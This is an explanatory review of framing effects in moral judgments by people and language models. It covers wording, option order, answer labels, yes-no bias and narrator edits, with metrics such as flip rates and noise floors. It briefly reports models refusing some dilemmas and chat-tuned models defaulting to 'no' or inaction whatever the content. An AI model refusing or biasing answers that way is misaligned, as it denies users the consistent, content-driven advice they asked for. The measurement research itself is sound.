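# Framing effects in language-model moral judgments and what debiasing should preserve

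## What is a framing effect, and how is a model's moral verdict measured?

A framing effect occurs when presenting the same case differently changes people's judgment of it. The choice of words, the order of the options, or the identity of the narrator can cause this change. Psychologists have documented such effects in human moral judgment for decades. More recently, researchers have looked for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's *verdict* is its answer to a moral question, such as which of two actions to take or who is at fault in a quarrel.

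Procedures for reducing framing effects are called *debiasing*. A model that answered "tell the truth" to every question about lying would show no framing effects, but it would also give the same advice about lying to keep a surprise party secret and lying to a murderer at the door. Anyone who measures framing effects therefore also has to measure whether the model still responds to morally relevant differences between cases.

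### Framing in human judgment

The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students read that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option, Program A. Another 155 students read the same story, with the same two programmes described by how many would die. Under Program C "400 people will die", while Program D offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option, Program C, although it has the same outcome as Program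 A.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. When the text speaks of lives saved, the reference point is 600 deaths. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure option looks better than the gamble. When the text speaks of deaths, the reference point is that nobody dies. Losing 400 people feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, and now the gamble looks better. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a view of two mountains: which one looks taller should not depend on where the viewer stands. (Some psychologists reply that the two wordings convey slightly different information, for instance that "200 will be saved" suggests *at least* 200.)

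The disease problem mixes morality with attitudes to risk. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, used dilemmas in which either one set of people or another would die. Half the participants read a version worded in terms of killing and half read one worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes, and the wording strongly influenced their answers. One dilemma was the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five workmen onto a track with one. According to Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, people were more willing to approve of pulling the lever when it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of the dilemmas. Order mattered in a series built from a single kind of dilemma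 but had no major effect in two other series, so even in people, order effects depend on the material.

Training in philosophy does not seem to protect people from these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and in two comparison groups. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested whether reflection would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and told half of them to reflect, to consider other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Participants rated the lever case and a case in which someone pushes a hiker into the trolley's path. When the lever case came first, 24% of all respondents rated the two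 acts as morally equal; when the push came first, 45% did. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else, and neither reflection nor self-reported expertise reduced the shift. On problems modelled on the disease case, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% when they were described as people saved.

The typical human effect is smaller than in these cases. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants, all comparing positive with negative descriptions of moral cases. In studies that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, so the two groups' answers differed by half a standard deviation. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the effect to 0.22. The effect in the original disease problem was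 about 1.2, by the usual conversion from percentages.

Most of these studies show each version to different people, so they measure how far a group moved but not who would have changed their mind. Demaree-Cotton calls a belief "determined by a frame" if the person would have held an inconsistent belief had only the frame changed, and estimates the share of such beliefs from the difference between groups. McDonald and colleagues object that this inference is invalid. One reason is that switches in opposite directions cancel out, so the difference between groups understates how many people switched. This problem largely disappears with a language model, because a researcher can give it one version and then give the same model the other version in a fresh session that keeps no trace of the first.

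### From a model's text to a verdict

Suppose someone asks a model whether it is acceptable to lie to protect a friend. A test needs a definite case, for example:

> Your friend is in your flat. An angry neighbour knocks and asks whether she is there. If he finds out, he will shout at her for a few minutes.

In a *forced choice*, the researcher allows only fixed answers, such as "A: I tell him the truth" and "B: I lie and say she is out". The answers are easy to count, but the format rules out "it depends" and introduces other influences, such as *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. In a free-text format, the model gives advice in its own words. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but someone must then decide which verdict each reply gives, and some give none. Forced-choice answers also need a little interpretation, because a model may write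 "B", "Option B" or "I would say she is out". Researchers commonly use text-matching rules for this, sometimes with a second language model to classify replies that the rules cannot.

The same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged; close to 0, it almost always takes the most likely token. If the probability of answering "lie" is 60%, a researcher learns little from a single answer at temperature 1, so it is better to treat the verdict as a probability and estimate it.

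Researchers measure a model's verdict either by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by reading the answer probabilities directly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read the probabilities of the answer's first token, which requires no repeated sampling. This method assumes that the first token expresses the model's preference. Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and models that do so sometimes reach different conclusions, but Wasson and colleagues had to run theirs with reasoning switched off. Direct reading also requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

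### Pairs, flips and noise

A single verdict cannot reveal a framing effect. For that one needs two versions of a case. Here is the neighbour again in different words:

> An angry neighbour is at your door, asking if your friend is in your flat. She is, and if he finds out, he will shout at her for a few minutes.

Nothing that bears on the right answer has changed, so this version and the original form an *irrelevant pair*. A model that gives the same verdict to both shows *invariance*. Now keep the original wording and change only the final sentence:

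> Your friend is in your flat. An angry neighbour knocks and asks whether she is there. If he finds out, he will beat her badly.

The original and this version form a *relevant pair* because the harm that a lie would prevent has become much greater. *Responsiveness* means that the verdict, or its strength, changes in the right direction, which here is towards lying. Most people would find that direction obvious in this example, but in others, deciding whether a difference is relevant is itself a moral question.

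The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes. A flip appears to be a fault when the difference between the two versions is morally irrelevant, but it may be sensible when the difference is relevant. A model that gives the same verdict in every case has a flip rate of zero on both kinds of pair.

Random sampling can change a model's verdict even when the wording has no effect. If a model answers "lie" 60% of the time to both the original case and the reworded one, and a researcher asks each version once, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. This is the *noise floor*, the rate at which a model gives different answers when asked the identical question twice. For a model that answers "lie" 95% of the time, it would be 9.5%. A flip rate means little unless the researcher subtracts, or at least reports, the noise floor for the same model and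 the same kind of case, because close dilemmas produce many flips by chance alone.

Taking the majority answer over many samples reduces the noise, though less so when the probability is near one half. It also hides changes in probability that don't flip the answer. If the chance of "lie" rises from 55% to 95% when the threat becomes a beating, the majority answer stays the same even though the model has clearly responded. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore record both whether the probability crosses 0.5 and how far it moves.

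### Averaging over ways of asking

One influential way to measure a model's verdict on a case, rather than its reaction to a particular sentence, is to ask the same question in several equivalent ways and average the results. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*.

Their starting point is the *action likelihood*, the total probability of all the replies that express a preference for a given action. For the neighbour case, this adds up the chances of "B", "Option B", "I would say she is out" and so on. The *marginal action likelihood* is the average of this quantity over a set of question forms. If $x$ is the case, $a$ an action, and $z$ one of the forms in a set $\mathcal{Z}$, then

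$$p(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the weight of each form. In principle the weights should reflect how users really ask such questions. Nobody has a good estimate of that, so Scherrer and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst and themselves weight all forms equally.

They used three templates, in which the model answers A or B, repeats the action it prefers, or answers yes or no to whether it prefers one action to the other. Each template presents the actions in both orders, making six forms. For each form, they drew five or ten answers at temperature 1 and calculated the share that chose each action. If a model chooses to lie to the neighbour in 9, 7, 8, 6, 9 and 3 out of ten answers across the six forms, its marginal action likelihood for lying is 42 out of 60, or 0.7. They excluded invalid replies and refusals from the count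 and assigned 0.5 to any form with no valid answers, so a model that always refuses gets the same score as one that is undecided.

The cases came from *MoralChoice*, a dataset the researchers built for the purpose, which later researchers have reused heavily. Each entry has a short description and two possible actions. The scenarios draw on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios one action is clearly better, as when a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run them over. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted these, and three human annotators judged each one. In 680 high-ambiguity scenarios both actions have something against them, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand, had another OpenAI model produce 2,000 more in the same style, and removed the duplicates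 and the incoherent ones.

Because marginal action likelihood is an average over question forms, two models can both score 0.5 and behave very differently. One might lie whenever lying is the first option listed and tell the truth whenever it is the second. The other might choose either option with equal probability, whatever the order. To distinguish such models, Scherrer and colleagues compute two more numbers. *Question-form consistency* measures how closely the answers under each form resemble the average over all forms, with 1 meaning that they are identical. The average entropy within each form measures how undecided the model is once the wording is fixed. The first model scores 0 on both measures, and the second scores 1 on both.

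The difference showed up among the 28 models they tested. Several of the smallest looked uncertain even in the low-ambiguity scenarios. Three small OpenAI models were confident under any one form but inconsistent between forms, partly because of the order of the options. Small models from Google and the BigScience project were consistent but unsure. All of these models are long obsolete, but the distinction applies to any model.

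The method is still in use. Sauter and Schirmer applied it to 22 models with the same three templates, two orders and ten repetitions, which gave 60 answers per scenario. They then changed the facts of the cases to see how the answers changed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) also takes its dilemmas from MoralChoice, but computes the probability of each action from the model's raw output scores.

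Averaging removes the influence of wording from the estimate, but wording still influences the model's individual answers, including the one a user gets by asking a question once. Wasson and colleagues asked five recent models which of two moral violations was worse, over many pairs, and used the answers to work out how each model ranked the underlying principles, such as loyalty or care. There were 30 sets of comparisons, one for each model at each of six levels of severity. In 26 of them, reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or changed where the answers failed to form one. Yet when the researchers averaged over orders and severity levels, four of the five models seemed to have a coherent ranking, and these rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from that model's individual sets.

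## How far do question wording, answer labels and option order move the verdict?

If you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem, "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?" pose the same choice, so anyone who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. Language models often answer "no" to both. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) documented this tendency and compared it with human answers. The roommate example comes from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, which also reports how large the effects were.

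### Yes, no and doing nothing

In the first of four studies, Cheung and colleagues gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and to 285 people from a representative US sample (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The dilemmas covered topics such as medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The collective action problems set self-interest against the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water in a drought.

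In the dilemmas, the models favored inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference *omission bias*, and people have it too. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, according to 404 Media. For example, someone who hates a job that helps many people can choose the altruistic option by not quitting. Whether omission bias is an error is disputed, since many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but a preference for the word "no" is much harder to defend.

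If the question is "Should I do it?", a model might answer "no" because it prefers saying "no" or because it prefers inaction. Rewording the question so that "yes" means doing nothing separates the two preferences. In their second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas this way while keeping them logically equivalent. The models still showed both biases, while the human answers stayed fairly stable. The third study used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers asked both about doing something and about not doing it.

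A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of two opposite questions, so over many pairs the numbers of yeses and noes should be equal. In the Reddit cases, the imbalance averaged 4.6 percentage points for humans and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because random sampling produces double yeses as readily as double noes. That makes the measure less vulnerable to noise than a flip rate, which noise always increases.

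The last study looked for the cause. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings so that it behaves as a helpful assistant. The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version fine-tuned for chat, and Centaur, which another group had fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Fine-tuning alone cannot be the cause, since Centaur was fine-tuned too. Maier attributes the biases to training models towards replies that companies and users rate highly. That is plausible, but the study compared only one family of models and did not test the parts of chat training separately, so the cause could equally be another part, such as the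 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Letters, numbers and the order on the page

An answer format can also make a model appear to hold moral values it doesn't have. The clearest example comes from work on the Moral Machine, a large survey of public opinion about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave such scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. Takemoto used the choices to estimate how much each attribute of a group, such as its size or its members' ages, raised its chance of being spared. The models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

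Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment on a small Llama 2 model with 50,000 scenarios and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) in nearly every valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

The opposite preferences were unexpected, because a model that always picks (B) ignores who lives and who dies and so should show no preferences. They arose because the code that generated the scenarios had not spread the attributes evenly over the two labels. Case 1 favoured the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 scenarios, and the old over the young in 6,385 of 8,456. A model that always chose "Case 1" because of its label would therefore have seemed to favour larger groups and the elderly.

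Oh and Demberg rewrote the code so that each attribute was equally likely to appear under either label. With the balanced scenarios, two versions of OLMo picked Case 2 at least 95% of the time and showed almost no preference on most attributes. Larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4, kept some preferences, though many differed from those Takemoto had reported.

The researchers then tested four open models on 16 forms of the prompt, combining eight layouts with two styles of label. The table gives the share of choices that differed from those made under the original prompt.

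| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels exchanged, texts left in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Texts exchanged, labels left in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Hash signs between the instruction and the cases | 22% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| *Same choice under all 16 forms* | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

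Choosing at random would give 50% in each of the first four rows. Llama 2 changed 97% of its choices in one of the other layouts, which used letters and added an instruction never to begin a reply with "I", to stop refusals. Its valid answers had mostly been "Case 1" under the original prompt and were always "(B)" under the new one, so it had switched from one default answer to another.

Mistral's figures are what one would expect from position bias, not from the attachment to a particular label that Oh and Demberg infer. Exchanging the labels hardly affected which group Mistral spared, but exchanging the texts usually changed it.

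Some of the smaller effects may be mostly noise, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and did not report how often choices change when the same prompt is repeated. For Llama 3.1 70B with the "Case" labels, four trivial format changes each altered between 10.9% and 11.7% of choices. That such different edits had such similar effects suggests that much of the change is random variation between samples. The 37% for swapped labels, or 52% when the labels are letters, is too large to dismiss as mostly noise.

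Which choices changed also matters. For each attribute, Oh and Demberg selected about a thousand scenarios in which the two groups differed only in that attribute. They compared three answers to each scenario, one under the original prompt and two under an altered layout, and counted a flip unless all three agreed. By this count, Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 16% of the scenarios that set humans against pets, 22% of those that set more lives against fewer, and 70% of those that differed only in gender. Three coin tosses fail to agree 75% of the time, so the model was close to guessing about gender. That is hard to call a moral failing, because gender alone gives no good reason to prefer either group and the model still has to choose.

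As a control, the researchers wrote scenarios with an obvious answer, in which one option killed a group and the other spared the same group. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time on average with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Llama 2 chose correctly 90% of the time with "Case" labels but only 51% with letters, so its trouble in the dilemmas was partly a failure to handle the format. The larger model could follow the instructions, and Oh and Demberg conclude that it fails at moral reasoning. But many of the dilemmas may have been close to a tie for it, and labels and positions may affect its choice only when little else does. Deciding between these explanations requires a measure of how close to a tie a case is that does not depend on labels.

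### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides such a measure and a way to find which feature of a question changed the answer. Suppose we ask a model about the friend hiding from an angry neighbour: "Do you approve of lying? Answer yes or no." If it answers "no", it has rejected lying, but it has also used the word "no" and chosen the option printed last. Asking "Do you oppose lying?" reverses the meaning of the answer. If the model answers "no" again, something other than its view of lying is affecting its answers, but we can't tell what from this one change.

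Printing the options in both orders helps. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer, each driven by one thing only.

| Question | Model in favour of lying | Model drawn to the word "no" | Model drawn to the last option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? Yes or no | yes | no | no |
| Approve? No or yes | yes | no | yes |
| Oppose? Yes or no | no | no | no |
| Oppose? No or yes | no | no | yes |

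The second and third models are indistinguishable when the questions use only the usual order, "yes or no", but every column is different when all four questions are included. A real model mixes these tendencies, and Huang estimates the strength of each by comparing averages over the four versions.

Even this does not distinguish a model drawn to the word "no" from one that tends to reject whatever it is asked about, whichever word expresses the rejection, because both give the same answers. So Huang also replaces the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no", and independently varies the verb, the letter that stands for "yes", and the order of the two options. This gives eight versions of each question. A model drawn to the letter A picks A in all eight, which counts as affirming in four and rejecting in the other four, so its preference for A cancels out in the average. If a model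 still affirms more often than it rejects across all eight, it has a pull towards affirming as such, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*.

Huang asked the questions about 20 dilemmas, taken almost word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. The experiment used 1.35 million requests to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang tested most models at several levels of reasoning, for 23 configurations in total. The main results are based on 18 of the dilemmas, because the models often refused to answer the other two, which were about a vet.

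The two oldest Claude models were strongly biased towards "no". On a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.74, split more evenly between the two.

Several newer models look much better on the same test. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored −0.08, with a margin of error that includes zero. An auditor who relied on this flip test would probably pass the model. But with letters for answers, Luna had a verdict attachment of +0.42, meaning it affirmed about 71% of the time when a consistent model would affirm 50%. Huang found the same pull with other pairs of labels, such as 1 and 2, and at every level of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, with a flip score of +0.07 and a verdict attachment of +0.26 when its reasoning was off.

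It is less clear how much can be concluded from the +0.42. The two versions of Huang's question differ in a single verb, "approve" or "oppose". When Huang instead rewrote the whole question, asking about one course of action and then about its alternative, as Cheung and colleagues had done, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the margins of error included zero. Much of the effect therefore seems specific to this pair of verbs, which would make it a narrower framing effect than a general tendency to agree.

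A more basic objection to the verbs is that a person can coherently neither approve nor oppose, and would then answer "no" to both questions without bias. The choice between leaving a call and staying on it has no such middle ground. Huang grants that forced answers cannot fully rule this out, but gives two pieces of evidence against it. First, the pull towards "no" largely disappears when letters replace the words. If the models were expressing neutrality, it should persist. Second, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both without reasoning, were each near a tie between the options on almost every dilemma, yet they differed hugely in how strongly they favoured the word "no". If neutral models answered "no" to both questions, both should have done so.

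Reasoning before answering reduced the largest biases, from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Claude Opus 5, but it did not reduce every bias. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the maximum setting almost removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no flip bias without reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. In Luna, the flip score hardly changed, while the hidden verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Models also do not always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of requests.

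The models in Cheung and colleagues' 2025 study leaned towards "no", and so do the older Claude models in Huang's set, but some of the newer ones lean slightly towards "yes" or hardly lean at all. Subtracting a standard amount cannot correct for yes-no bias, because its direction, size and make-up depend on the model and on how much it reasons.

### Why a small shift may not mean robustness

Huang measures how close a case is to a tie by asking the model to rate how acceptable each course of action is on a numerical scale, rather than asking yes/no questions. The question has 24 versions, which vary the range of the scale, which end means "acceptable", and the wording. The average difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, is the model's *stance*, written $\theta$. A value near zero means that the model rates both courses about equally. Typically, only about a tenth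 of the variation in ratings between versions came from the model answering identical questions differently, and the rest came from the form of the question. Averaging over the versions is meant to cancel the effect of form.

Huang then links the stance to the forced answer. Let $P$ be the probability that the model chooses a given course:

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

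The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers give probabilities near 1, and large negative numbers give probabilities near 0. The model's susceptibility to the frame is $m$, which one wording adds to the stance and its counterpart subtracts. A smaller $s$ makes the answer respond more sharply to the result, so the model is more decisive.

If $\theta = 0.5$, $m = 1$ and $s = 1$, the model chooses the course with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.82, under the favourable wording and $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, under the unfavourable one, so the majority verdict flips. If the stance is instead $\theta = 2$ and $s = 0.2$, with $m$ still at 1, the probabilities become $\sigma(15)$ and $\sigma(5)$, both above 0.99. The verdict no longer flips, although the effect of the wording, $m$, is the same size. Huang's own stances never exceed 1, but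 round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

Susceptibility to wording is hidden when the stance is well above $m$ in magnitude. Decisiveness alone would not have hidden it, since with $\theta = 0.5$, $m = 1$ and $s = 0.2$ the two probabilities are 0.999 and 0.08, a wider gap than before. With values closer to those Huang found, $m = 0.4$ and $s = 0.1$, a model gives practically the same answer under both wordings when its stance is 0.8, and opposite answers when its stance is 0.1. This model would pass a test made up of easy cases but fail one made up of close cases.

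Three of Huang's configurations had flip scores near zero, for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where any susceptibility ought to show, and its estimated $m$ for the answer word was −0.03, with a margin from −0.12 to +0.09. That is fairly good evidence that the words "yes" and "no" do not sway it much, although with letters it had a verdict attachment of +0.22. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas. According to the fitted formula, its score was low because a pull towards "no" opposed a pull towards the first option, and its firm stances mostly hid both. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive, with $s$ at 0.03, that the data could not show whether it was susceptible.

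The formula simplifies by assuming that a frame has an equally strong effect in both directions and that one curve fits all the dilemmas. Each estimate also rests on at most 18 dilemmas. Still, the paired answers agreed where the model had a firm stance and differed where it did not, and this qualitative pattern does not depend on those details. The same pattern would explain why, in Oh and Demberg's work, Llama 3.1 70B was steady about humans and pets but erratic about gender.

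In the formula, a large $s$ also shrinks the gap between wordings, because the model then answers almost at random whatever the question. With $\theta = 0$ and $m = 0.4$, the gap is 0.96 when $s$ is 0.1 and only 0.21 when $s$ is 0.95. So the pretrained Llama model might have shown little yes-no bias because it was less decisive than the chat version, rather than because the wording influenced it less. Comparing raw biases cannot distinguish these explanations, so it cannot settle where the bias originates. Temperature does not indicate $s$ either, since Huang ran every model at a temperature of 1 and still found values of $s$ from 0.03 to 0.95.

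### Letting the model answer in its own words

To avoid the problems caused by fixed answers, Huang also instructed the model to decide each dilemma and state a single course of action in its own words, without "yes", "no" or a letter. A separate model then read each reply and recorded which course it chose. The bias could reappear at this stage, so Huang compared judges from two model families.

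The models seldom hedged. Both judges found a definite choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and they never recorded opposite choices in the 22,471 replies where both found a definite one. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply made a definite choice. Reversing the order in which a judge saw the options changed none of its recorded choices in 2,257 comparisons. Huang also read 120 difficult replies without knowing the judges' labels and nearly always agreed with them on the direction of the choice, but less often on whether there was one. For unclear replies, Huang recommends recording that the model did not decide and passing the case on, rather than forcing it into a category.

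Agreement between judges shows that the replies are easy to read, but not that they express the same view that the other methods measure. To check this, Huang compared the free-text choices with the stances from the numerical ratings, dilemma by dilemma, and found a median correlation of 0.87. The correlation with the yes/no answers was equally high once Huang had averaged over the opposite wordings and orders. The three methods therefore rank the cases in roughly the same way, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models have no moral stance independent of the question format. Huang kept the text of every story fixed, so this result does not show how changes to the dilemma itself would affect the answers.

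## How far do the narrator, the tone and unrelated details move the verdict?

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel choose whose voice to tell it in, how confident to sound and how much incidental detail to include. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited thousands of real stories and compared the verdicts before and after to measure how such choices affect them.

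### Editing a quarrel without changing it

The stories were 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Its readers blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The researchers had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B choose among the same five verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited each post in eleven ways. A verdict on an edited post counted as flipped if it differed from the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original.

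| Edit | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | The conversation happens over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Remove a background sentence | The narrator's height, age and weight | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was warm for the season | 8.1% |
| Others support the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
| Narrator expresses guilt | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
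| Other party has a history | "This is just how she always acts" | 10.6% |
| Narrator claims innocence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Others blame the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Narrator has a history | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Retell in the first person, without Reddit terms | "AITA for…" becomes "Am I at fault for…" | 21.3% |
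| Retell in the third person | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

The first three edits, which the researchers call surface edits, flipped 7.5% of verdicts overall. The six persuasion cues flipped 10.8%, and the two retellings, which the researchers call changes of point of view, flipped 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict, although one noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

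As a noise floor, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the share of original posts on which a model's three runs did not all agree. This was 8.3% on average, so they conclude that surface edits have about as much effect as chance. But that floor is too high for the comparison, because three runs have more opportunities to disagree than a single new answer has to differ from the majority. Suppose a post draws only two verdicts from a model, the rarer one with probability $q$. The three runs disagree with probability $3q(1-q)$. A fourth run differs from the majority of the first three with probability

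$$q(1-q)\,\bigl[1 + 4q(1-q)\bigr]$$

which is always between one third and two thirds of the first figure. The last column of the next table applies this correction.

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Retellings | Three runs disagree | Comparable noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
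| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |

On this estimate, surface edits changed some verdicts in GPT-4.1 and Claude, and perhaps none in DeepSeek. Some of those changes may not be errors. In a post about body image, for example, Gemini removed a "non-essential" sentence that gave the narrator's height and weight, and at least three of the four models then changed their verdict.

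The retellings clearly flipped more verdicts than any version of the noise floor, but it is doubtful that the narrator's point of view is the reason. The first-person version kept the same narrator and still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. For the retellings, Gemini rewrote the whole post instead of one sentence, and the researchers gave the models new instructions and new answer labels, such as "At_Fault" in place of "YTA", the forum's abbreviation for "You're the Asshole". New labels alone changed many choices in Oh and Demberg's experiments, so they could account for much of the 21.3%. The third-person version flipped only six percentage points more than the first-person one. That difference is a better estimate of the effect of the narrator's voice, though even these two versions had different labels. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support the conclusion that models treat narrative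 perspective as morally informative.

### What narrators say about themselves

In one post, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her a cup of tea, though caffeine often makes her anxious. He asks whether she is sure and gently tries to dissuade her, and she feels judged. The post ends "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??" Three of the four models found no one at fault and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. After Gemini replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed the man, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

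Across all the posts, adding claims of innocence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, although the claims were meant to help the narrator. Adding reports that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious.

The direction of the flips supports half of this. The cues meant to incriminate narrators moved 1,931 verdicts from clearing them to blaming them and 601 the other way. The cues meant to exonerate narrators also moved more verdicts towards blame than away from it, 1,404 against 938, or 1.5 to 1. The ratio was also 1.5 to 1 for the retellings, which had no intended direction, but 1.2 to 1 for retellings and surface edits together. Whether the exonerating cues backfired as a group therefore depends on which edits are used as the baseline.

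These pairs also isolate framing less well than the others. An admission that "this isn't the first time" is new evidence about the narrator's conduct, so a changed verdict may be reasonable. Some edits also deleted details. For example, Gemini removed "I felt bad for blowing up" before adding a claim of innocence, and the loss of that remorse could have changed the verdict on its own.

A neater design tests each cue in two versions, one favouring each option. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) uses this design on newer models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. In the main task, the model saves one of two groups, for example five young people or six old ones. The cues included "It would make me really happy if you favored" one group, a claim that a survey had preferred it, and three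 worked examples in which it was chosen. On average, a cue moved the choice rate by 15.0 percentage points, whereas repeating the experiment moved it by 1.1. On everyday dilemmas, the figures were 12.3 and 2.5.

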